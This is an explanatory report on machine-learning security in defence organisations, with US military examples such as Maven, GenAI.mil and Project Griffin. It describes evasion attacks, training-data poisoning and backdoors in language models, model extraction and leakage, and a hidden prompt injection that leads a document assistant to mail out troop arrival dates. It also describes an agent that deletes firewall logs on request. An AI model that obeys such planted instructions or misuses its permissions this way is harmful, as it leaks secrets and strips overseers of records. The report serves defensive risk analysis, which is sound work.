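# Reducing the security risks of machine learning in defence organisations to acceptable levels

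## What is being protected, and how is security risk normally handled?

Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Programmers give a computer a large collection of data and a procedure for finding patterns in it, and those patterns determine how the software behaves. Armed forces use such software to pick out vehicles in aerial video, search and summarise documents, manage supplies and speed up targeting. It has security weaknesses that ordinary software does not have, some of which nobody yet knows how to remove completely. Defence ministries adopt it anyway, largely because they fear falling behind rivals who do. They therefore have to work out how far they can reduce the risk and who decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

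### Models, weights and systems

The core of an ML system is a model, a very long formula that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as the label "truck". The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights. A model that recognises objects in images may have tens of millions of weights, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. Before training, the weights are random, so the outputs are useless.

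Suppose developers want a model that recognises military vehicles from the air. They collect many thousands of aerial photographs, and people mark every vehicle in them and write down its type. The computer runs a batch of photographs through the model, compares the outputs with the human labels and calculates a single number, the loss *L*, which is large when the outputs are badly wrong. For every weight *w* it then works out whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

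$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The fraction is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this with new batches, often hundreds of thousands of times. The developers then test the model on photographs that were not used in training. If it makes few enough errors, they freeze the weights and start using the model. Developers train a language model in the same way, but on text, to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further on examples of good answers.

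The weights matter for security partly because they are the valuable product of the whole effort. Anyone who copies the file can run and study the model on their own machines, without the original data or the cost of the computing used to train it. The weights also matter because people can't read them. No programmer wrote a rule for telling a tractor from a missile launcher, so if the model confuses them, engineers have no faulty line to correct. The usual remedy is more data and more training, which may replace these errors with others.

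The model is only one part of the system, which also includes the cameras or databases that feed it, the software that prepares its inputs, the computers it runs on and the people who act on its outputs. In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises designers to treat the model as one component among many and to work out how a successful attack on it would affect the rest of the system. The agency adds that designers need an independent way to detect a sudden rise in the error rate, because they cannot rely on the model to reveal it. After a successful attack, an image model outputs a wrong label in the same format as a right one, often with the same confidence score.

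### A surveillance drone and a document assistant

Imagine a drone that circles over a border region and films the ground. Analysts cannot watch all the video, so a model on board examines each frame, draws a box around anything it classes as a military vehicle, and adds a label and a confidence score. The drone sends the marked frames to an analyst, who decides whether to look more closely.

An enemy would most like the model to draw no box around its vehicles, since a person may never look at a launcher that the model misses. The enemy also benefits when the model marks things that aren't military vehicles. If it marks dozens of plywood decoys, the analysts lose a day on them, and if it labels a bus as a troop carrier, it could lead to an attack on civilians. The drone may also come down on the enemy's side of the border with the model's weights in its computer. Enemy engineers could then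 test camouflage against the real model in a workshop before risking any trucks.

A staff officer might ask an AI assistant on a military network which bridges on a route can carry a 60-tonne vehicle. The system searches a library of orders, manuals and engineering reports, then gives the question and the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

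The library is the obvious target, because the assistant gathers in one place information that a spy would otherwise have to collect piece by piece. The questions are also valuable, since a week of queries about one port suggests where a headquarters plans to go. An enemy who added or changed a document in the library might also alter the answers, and so send the 60-tonne vehicle over a bridge too weak to carry it.

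### How widely the US military uses such systems

Both examples are imaginary, but each has a large counterpart in the US Department of Defense. The drone's counterpart is Maven, which the department began in 2017. *Artificial Intelligence* (US Government Accountability Office (GAO), 2026) describes it as software that automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, so that commands can find them and direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the American software company Palantir. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the platform combines object detection from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply chain status. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the department's AI chief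 estimates that it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Combining systems in this way gives commanders a single picture, but it also means that one successful attack could have wider effects.

A senior Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, in which Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. At that pace, a great deal depends on how well the software does the first sorting. The expansion has continued since, and from October 1 the Marine Corps told organisations at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts.

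The office in charge of Maven, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), was recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office. The new name follows a presidential order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", and does not reflect a change in the technology. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm in late November who was directing the Maven programme.

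The document assistant's counterpart is GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 and gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. It started with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok followed in August 2026. Anthropic's Claude is absent because the company and the department fell out over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, a US rating for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

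GenAI.mil users can upload their own files and have a model answer from them, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The CDAO has also been moving the data of GAMECHANGER, its search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into the portal. The result is very close to the imaginary assistant, except that it runs on an unclassified network. Officials plan to put the most advanced commercial models on the secret and top-secret networks too.

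The number of users is a little uncertain. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes figures an official gave on September 22, 2026. The official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million seemed to use it almost daily. The same official said that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI of any kind at the start of 2025. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title. The portal cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had, so one figure must be out of date or count something else. By either figure, more than half the workforce has tried it.

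Officials told GAO that there were 378 AI use cases across the department as of February 2026. A use case is a specific situation in which the department uses AI. Those the auditors examined included automatic target recognition and software agents. The total is a poor guide to scale, since a minor office tool and a targeting platform could each count as one use case.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

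Security engineers usually describe what they protect as three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or the system's behaviour, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. According to the NCSC, attackers have already compromised all three in systems that use AI.

Ordinary software can lose them too, but ML adds new ways to lose them. For example, if developers have trained the document assistant's model on classified reports, a user without clearance might phrase a question so that the model reproduces a sentence from one of them. This is a loss of confidentiality, and permissions on the original files don't prevent it, because the model can rebuild the sentence from its weights.

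An enemy can attack integrity by putting a pattern on a launcher's roof that makes the drone's model label the launcher a farm lorry. The software runs as its developers built it but still gives the output the enemy wanted. Conventional defences such as passwords, encryption and virus scanners have nothing to detect, because nobody has broken into a computer or changed any code.

An enemy could also disrupt availability through the model's input, for example by scattering cheap objects that the model classes as vehicles. If the model marks hundreds of them in every frame, the onboard computer may fall behind the video, or analysts may get so many false alarms that they switch the model off.

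Losing one security property often makes it easier to lose another. The NCSC warns that knowledge of a model's design, performance or training data helps an attacker to develop attacks on it. An attacker who steals the weights has therefore breached confidentiality, and may later use them to breach integrity by repainting launchers so that the model mislabels them. Which property matters most depends on the job. For the drone it is probably integrity, because people act on its labels within minutes. For an assistant with access to war plans, confidentiality matters at least as much.

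### From threat to residual risk

A threat is someone with the means and the will to do harm, and a vulnerability is a weakness they could use. An enemy brigade with paint and time is a threat to the drone, and the model's sensitivity to odd patterns is a vulnerability the brigade could exploit. Risk combines the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability with the damage that would follow. A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the likelihood or the damage, such as encrypting the weights or requiring two analysts to agree. The risk before any controls is called the inherent risk, and the risk that remains afterwards is the residual risk.

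To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in 100 flights the drone passes over 50 enemy launchers, half of which carry the deceptive pattern, and that the pattern works four times out of five. The enemy then hides 50 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20 launchers, and the inherent risk is the harm that those 20 can do. If the drone's owners add a heat-sensing camera that catches 15 of the 20, the residual risk is the harm from the other five.

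Arithmetic like this works well for floods and worn-out engines. It is less reliable against an opponent, who can find out about the heat camera and buy insulating covers, after which the five may rise back towards 20. An estimate of residual risk therefore goes out of date, sometimes quickly, even when nothing in the system has changed. Officials seldom have figures this exact, and commonly sort risks into levels such as low, moderate and high.

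Textbook risk management offers four responses. An organisation can avoid a risk by giving up the activity that creates it, which for the drone means flying without the model. It can reduce the risk with controls. It can transfer the risk to somebody else, usually through insurance or a contract. Or it can accept the risk, which in a well-run organisation means that someone with the authority to do so records a decision to carry on. Transfer is less useful to an army than to a bank, because the army still loses the convoy even if the supplier has to pay for repairs to the faulty model.

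Ordinary software security relies heavily on patches to reduce risk. When researchers find a flaw in a mail program, for example, the maker corrects the code and customers install the new version, which removes the vulnerability. Many weaknesses of ML models have no equivalent fix. The NCSC's guidance states that designers will never be able to assure complete security against adversaries, that existing defences have significant limitations, and that many of them may be imperfect or untested outside research.

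When an organisation cannot remove a weakness, it can make the weakness harder to exploit, restrict what the model can access and what its outputs can trigger, accept the remaining risk, or decline to use the model. Restriction is a form of risk reduction, but it is listed separately because its main drawback is that it makes the model less useful. The NCSC suggests surrounding a model with conventional components, such as fixed if-then rules, that limit its effect on the wider system, but concedes that this may also limit the model's benefits. A document assistant that can read only unclassified manuals has no secrets to leak, but it will not be much help to an officer planning an operation. Declining to use a model also leaves some risk. Without the model, most of the drone's video goes unwatched, so a launcher in that footage would go unnoticed even without special paint.

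## How can an adversary attack a trained model, and why is there no simple patch?

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Data poisoning plants or alters training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model itself. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) uses almost the same division, but calls privacy attacks "oracle attacks" because the attacker learns by querying the model. Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads.

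### Evasion

Suppose the drone's camera takes a picture *x* of a launcher, so the correct label *y* is "launcher". The model *f* turns the picture into an output, and the loss *L* measures how wrong that output is. The attacker looks for a small change δ to the pixels that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the limit on that size. If ε is small enough, a person looking at the altered picture still sees a launcher. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "farm lorry", instead looks for the change that minimises the loss for that label.

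A very simple model shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and a score above zero means "launcher". Say that the picture has 10,000 pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1, and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. One pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But every pixel pushes the score in the same direction, so the total is

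$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

If the original picture scored 0.6, the altered one scores −0.4 and the model no longer detects a launcher, even though no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range.

Random noise of the same strength does far less damage, because most of the pushes cancel out. The typical shift is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. A model can therefore work well on grainy or badly lit video and still fail on a change of the same size that an attacker has chosen.

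Researchers had found such attacks on linear spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently extended them to neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition. These are not linear, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel. This is nearly the same calculation that developers use in training, except that the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in the harmful direction:

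$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Projected gradient descent is stronger. It takes many smaller steps and trims the change back to the permitted size after each one.

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the weights but can submit pictures, watch how the labels or confidence scores change, and work out how to alter the pixels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. These methods would probably not help an enemy who only watches the drone fly past, because the labels go to an analyst on the drone's side.

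Such an enemy could build a substitute model, prepare an attack on it and hope that the attack also works on the real one. It often does, because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. The NCSC warns that these transfer attacks are especially effective when both models are built from the same public "parent" model. Developers often start from a public model to save money and training time, so an enemy may only need to know which one they chose.

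The drone's model is harder to attack than the linear example suggests. It has to find objects as well as name them, so the attacker must cause errors on many candidate boxes of different sizes at once. The attacker also has to use paint and canvas instead of changing pixels directly, and a painted pattern has to keep working as the angle, distance and light change.

### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker must get material into the model's training data but doesn't need access to the system in use. The crudest form makes the model worse at everything, which its owners will usually notice in ordinary tests. Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen inputs and is much harder to spot. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

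Someone working for the enemy at the company that labels the drone's training photographs could edit several hundred pictures of launchers, adding a small orange square to each launcher's roof and labelling the picture "farm lorry". Since the square always appears with that label, the model learns to rely on it. The finished model still passes its tests because none of the test photographs contains an orange square. Years later, the enemy can paint orange squares on its launchers so that the model classifies them as farm lorries.

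The attacker has to alter both the training data and the roofs, but doesn't need to know anything about the trained model's weights. Sometimes they don't need to control the labels either. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned picture has its correct label, though such attacks typically need more poisoned pictures.

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, so the largest models, which train on the most text, would be the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models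 from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared but leave it working normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016% of the training text. The group measured how unpredictable the output became after the trigger and counted a rise of 50 on their scale as success. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 in every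 model trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The finding does not show that 250 web pages could make a document assistant overstate the strength of bridges. The models were also small by current standards. However, Souly and colleagues also tested a more worrying case. They gave an existing 8-billion-weight model further training, known as fine-tuning, with examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. More reassuringly, a backdoor they planted to switch a model from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. Commercial models go through a great deal of later training, which may remove some backdoors.

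Two results from 2026 suggest that inspecting data before training can miss a lot. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told the AI model Claude to act as an attacker. Its task was to write training data that would pass a safety screen similar to those Anthropic uses, yet make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test favoured the attacker, who could practise against the screen, and Anthropic uses other defences too. An intelligence service that bought or stole a copy of a screening tool could also practise against it.

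Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can strengthen a poisoning attack. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained a trigger, the name Michael, but it never did. When they mixed the same examples with 100,000 clean ones, the model answered 72% of such prompts in German. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding clean pictures raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. The effect requires clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger, which is roughly what an honest supplier of the same kind of data would provide. An inspector who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone may therefore find nothing wrong, and then add the batch to clean data that activates the backdoor.

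### Theft and leakage

Attackers can also copy a model without access to its file. In model extraction, they send the model inputs, record the outputs and use the pairs to build a copy. Simple algebra is enough to copy a linear model. An all-black picture, with every pixel at zero, reveals any constant the model adds to its score, and a picture with a single white pixel then reveals that pixel's weight. For 10,000-pixel pictures, attackers can recover the whole model with 10,001 queries if it returns exact scores.

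Large neural networks are hard to recover this completely, because many different sets of weights produce identical outputs and the outputs alone cannot reveal which set the owner has. Even making a copy that always gives the same outputs would take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. But an attacker rarely needs an exact copy. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual result as a surrogate, a model trained on the original's answers until it closely agrees with the original. A surrogate that agrees with the drone's model on most pictures is good enough for testing camouflage.

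Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a model usually has a lower loss on a record it has trained on than on a similar one it has not. The simplest attack compares the record's loss with the average loss on the training data. If the average is 0.8 and the record's loss is 0.2, the record was probably in the training data. This test gives false alarms because some records are easy to predict even if the model has not trained on them. A more careful attacker trains several stand-in models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's output is closer to the real model's.

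In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs features of the training data from the model's outputs. In an example from Breier and colleagues, an attacker who knows only a person's name uses a face-recognition service to recover a recognisable image of their face. The image is usually a typical picture of that person, not a copy of any one photograph. Researchers have also reconstructed actual training examples from simple networks whose weights they had. A related attack, property inference, reveals facts about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records with a certain characteristic.

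These leaks matter a good deal when the training data are classified. Suppose an enemy suspects that one of its clerks is passing documents to a foreign intelligence service. It could give the clerk a unique false report and later use membership inference on the other side's assistant. If the report turns out to be in the training data, the enemy knows the clerk is the source. Property inference might show that a third of the drone model's training pictures contain snow, which would be a strong hint about where its owners expect to fight. Inversion could reveal roughly how a launcher looks to a secret sensor, and so how much detail the sensor picks up.

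Defence organisations would therefore be prudent to guard a model trained on secret pictures as closely as the pictures themselves. This is hard when the model is on a drone that may crash on the enemy's side, so its developers may have to choose between training on the best data they have and training on data they could accept the enemy seeing.

### Why one correction does not remove the weakness

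The developers could add the altered launcher picture to the training data with its correct label and retrain the model, which would then probably get that picture right. However, the attacker can run the same search against the new weights and will usually find another change that works. The developers also cannot test every possible picture in advance. If each of 10,000 pixels can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 24,000 digits. Testers of conventional software also rely on samples, but they can use the code to reason about the cases they haven't tested. Breier and colleagues point out that large inputs and complicated non-linear relationships make exhaustive testing of ML hard or even impossible.

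The computer scientist Florian Tramèr has shown that building a filter to detect altered pictures before they reach the model is essentially as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers bypassed ten proposed detection methods in one study and thirteen defences of various kinds in another. A new defence often looks strong because its inventors have tested it only against existing attacks, and it then fails when somebody designs an attack specifically against it.

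Backdoors are difficult to remove because, during training, an orange square on a roof is a pattern that predicts the label, just like the flat bed of a lorry. The NIST taxonomy reports that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender makes some assumption about the attack. Defenders can assume, for example, that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the data and search for it, but an attacker who learns of this assumption can try to violate it.

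Widely used machine learning methods have no mathematical proof of security, unlike some cryptographic methods, which are proven secure under stated conditions. Most defences therefore rest on evidence that they have worked so far. Developers can make attacks considerably harder, for instance by including attacked examples in training. But the European Defence Agency concludes that no single defence covers every vulnerability, and that defences may also make the model perform worse.

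### Are the weaknesses inherent?

A defence ministry might reasonably wait for better training methods if today's methods cause the weaknesses, but waiting will not help if the weaknesses are inherent in learning from data. Researchers debated this question most directly between 2018 and 2020, focusing mostly on evasion.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave an influential explanation of why these attacks work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They called a feature of a picture useful if it helps to predict the label, and non-robust if a small change to the picture can reverse what it indicates. Faint textures that people never notice can be both. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use such a texture as readily as the shape of a wheel. On this view, an attacker changes evidence that really was informative, and the model made no mistake in learning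 to use it.

In the main experiment, the researchers altered ordinary photographs slightly so that an existing model assigned each one to a randomly chosen wrong class. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong class. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. Yet a new model trained only on these photographs correctly classified about 63% of unaltered test photographs, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The visible shapes could not have taught the model the right labels, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about the classes.

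Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues went a step further in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), and argued that accuracy and resistance to attack can conflict. They constructed an artificial problem in which one strong cue points to the right label with probability *p*, and a large number of weak cues each carry a trace of information. The weak cues together are nearly always right, but a small change to the input can reverse all of them. The group proved that any model with an ordinary error rate of at most *a* has an accuracy under attack of no more than

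$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, a$$

If the strong cue is right 95% of the time and the model has an error rate of 1%, its accuracy under attack is at most 19 × 0.01, or 19%. A model can get 99% of cases right only by following the weak cues when they contradict the strong one, and the attacker creates that contradiction in cases where the strong cue was correct. A model that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Replacing it with the 99% model would gain four percentage points of accuracy in peacetime but lose most of the reliability against an enemy.

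The proof is sound, but it applies to a problem the group invented. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real pictures seem to be different. In several standard collections, they found that images from different classes were much further apart than twice the largest change that attackers in such studies are allowed to make. Where classes are this far apart, an attacker cannot alter a picture of one class enough to make it match a picture of another. A function that gives each picture and its slightly altered versions the same label can then be both accurate and robust. Yang's group therefore blamed the observed trade-off on training methods, which either fail to find such a function or find one that works poorly on new pictures.

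This is a good reply to the claim that the data make a trade-off unavoidable. Human eyesight supports the reply, since a 1% change in brightness does not fool an analyst. But the reply shows only that a suitable function exists, and a ministry needs a way to find that function from a limited number of photographs. It also covers only small changes. If the enemy throws a tarpaulin over the launcher and bolts on a wooden cab, the picture may really have become more like pictures of lorries, and a person would be fooled too.

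The question has no agreed answer in late 2026. Even within the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent, but also describe building a model that resists evasion and stays accurate as an open problem. They add that fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible without further assumptions. Yang's argument suggests that, for small changes to images, "inherent" is too strong a word if it covers every possible model, but the word fairly describes the trade-off in models that armed forces can actually buy.

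The case that the weakness is inherent seems stronger for poisoning and leakage. A method that learns from all its training examples will also learn from an attacker's, unless it has some other way to tell them apart. On leakage, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has shown that when the data include many rare cases, a model may need to memorise some training labels to reach nearly optimal accuracy. If the training set contains a single photograph of an unusual launcher, the model may be able to recognise that type only by memorising the photograph. Military data include many rare cases, and these are often the ones the owners most want to keep secret.

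## What do language models and AI agents add to the risk?

Prompt injection is possible because a language model takes in its instructions and its source material as one continuous text. It requires much less skill than the attacks on the drone, because the attacker only has to put a sentence in plain language in a file that somebody will open, and doesn't need the weights or any influence over training. The damage depends on what the model is connected to. An assistant that only writes answers can mislead its user, while an AI agent, which takes actions through software tools, can also send, change or delete things.

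### One stream of text

When a staff officer asks the document assistant a question, the software around the model assembles a single text called the prompt. It begins with the developers' standing instructions *s*, such as "answer only from the library". The officer's question *q* comes next, followed by the retrieved passages *d*. The model splits all of this into tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could follow:

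$$P(\text{next token} \mid s, q, d)$$

The model picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The formula does not give *s* a different kind of authority from *d*. Both are tokens that can raise or lower the probability of any word in the answer.

The developers can't stop *d* from influencing the output, because the assistant couldn't then answer from the library. They want the passages to change what the model writes about a bridge, but not what it does for the officer. Even this distinction is unclear, because military documents contain many legitimate instructions. If an officer asks for help with a form that says "complete section B first", the model should follow that instruction.

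Developers insert special markers between the parts of a prompt and train models to give the standing instructions priority. This usually works, but models learn the priority from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Wording unlike those examples may defeat the training, much as an unfamiliar pattern of pixels defeats the drone's model.

### From a planted sentence to a leak

A brigade is due to pass through a foreign port, and a local engineering firm sends the brigade's headquarters a survey of the cranes. Someone at the firm works for the enemy and has added an instruction, in white text on the white page, for any AI assistant that processes the survey to send the firm the brigade's arrival dates. The instruction is worded as a routine part of confirming the booking. An officer looks through the file, sees nothing odd and saves it in the library.

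A week later another officer asks the assistant which cranes can lift a tank. The search software retrieves the relevant page of the survey, and the hidden sentence comes with it because the software extracts text regardless of colour. The prompt now contains the officer's question and a second task the officer doesn't know about. If the model's training doesn't stop it from following the hidden sentence, the most likely continuation includes steps towards that second task.

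A language model can send a message only through tools that developers give it. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and conventional software carries it out. Here the model first writes a request to search the movement orders, which the officer is cleared to read. It then writes a request to send the dates to the firm. The mail software confirms that the officer may write to the firm and sends the message. The officer receives a correct answer about the cranes.

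The attacker has not broken any password or encryption, and the log shows only an authorised user's assistant writing to a known contractor. A closed network might block the message at its boundary, but many military networks exchange files with suppliers and allies. Office staff routinely work with files from outside, and GenAI.mil already lets users upload their own files.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

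Early websites had a similar problem with SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. They often built a command by pasting a visitor's words into it, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a form could make the database run it. The lasting remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a blank for the visitor's words. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, even if it is a valid command.

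David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is misleading. Engineers can enforce the separation between commands and data in a database because the database handles them differently. A language model has no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token. Developers try to add one with filters that look for injections, training that favours their instructions and labels that mark some text as data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection was.

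He suggests treating the model instead as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with more authority than the person manipulating it, like the assistant that could read movement orders the engineering firm could not. Engineers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy by correcting how it checks requests. With a language model, they can only make the confusion rarer and limit its consequences. The people who own the risk should therefore expect some risk that no product will remove, and if they can't tolerate it, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

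This argument is based on how current models work, and researchers might yet design one that processes instructions and data through separate channels. The data would still have to shape that model's answers, however, and defence ministries are buying the models that exist now. The history of SQL injection also offers little reassurance. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, and became rare only after years of breaches led developers to use a remedy they already had.

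### Defences against attackers who adapt

The best-known test of the available defences supports David C's pessimism. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

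Like the inventors of defences for image models, many of the inventors had tested their defences only against a fixed list of known attacks. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks on one such list, but adapted attacks got through both more than 95% of the time. The group also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found a way through in every scenario even though the fixed attacks all failed.

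Nasr and colleagues used ample computing power to test whether each defence could be broken, and did not set out to measure how much effort and computing power an attacker would need. A defence that failed their test may therefore still stop a casual attacker. They also tested each defence separately, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the percentages should not be read as current failure rates. But a foreign intelligence service is the kind of patient, well-funded attacker they had in mind. Although it cannot practise on a classified network, it can practise on the public versions of the commercial models that the US military uses.

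A defence that stops nearly everything may also not be enough when attempts are cheap. If each planted sentence has a 1% chance of working, and the enemy can place 200 differently worded ones in files that the assistant will read, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, which would lower the figure somewhat. Still, a 99% success rate would be poor for a system that protects war plans, even though it would be excellent for a spam filter.

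### Permissions multiply the harm

An injection can do only what the model's permissions allow. If the document assistant can read movement orders but not send messages, the dates at least stay inside the system. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call, and to judge the impact by the worst the attacker could do with it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, states that an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. In one of its examples, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and the finance system to avoid delays, and never reviews that access. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor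 tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, rewrites contracts and approves payments. The activity looks normal in the logs because it comes from a trusted agent.

In another of the guidance's examples, the threat comes from inside the organisation. An organisation lets an agent install security patches and gives it wide permission to change files. An employee who lacks those permissions asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators would need, whereas a human administrator might have asked why the employee wanted the logs deleted.

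Agents that trust one another spread the harm further. For example, five agents might each have access to a different military system and a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. If the agents are isolated, the expected loss is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 systems a year. If each accepts the others' messages without checking, one compromised agent can give an attacker access to all five systems. The chance that at least one agent is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, so the expected loss rises to 5 × 0.096 = 0.48 systems a year. This is almost five times as great, even though each agent is no easier to fool.

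The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. But they also note in the same guidance that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in the defence sector. Armed forces want to use agents for important work, which agents can't do without access.

### Project Griffin

The US Army is facing this problem in Project Griffin, a pilot programme to defend its networks with agents. The agents would take in data from the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders faster than human analysts. Officials want them partly because attackers now use AI. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told a conference that the Army would be at a disadvantage if it did not use AI as well. He expects the agents to work with a human operator at first and "perhaps in the future, even autonomously" (Lawrence, 2026,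 *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*).

The Army worries that the agents will enlarge its attack surface, the set of points where an enemy could try to get in or interfere. Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's cyber defences, told companies at the same event that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". The worry is serious because an agent defending a network has to read material that intruders have written, including their emails, file names and web requests, and any of it could contain an injection. An agent that can cut computers off from the network could then be tricked into disconnecting the Army's own machines or ignoring a real intruder.

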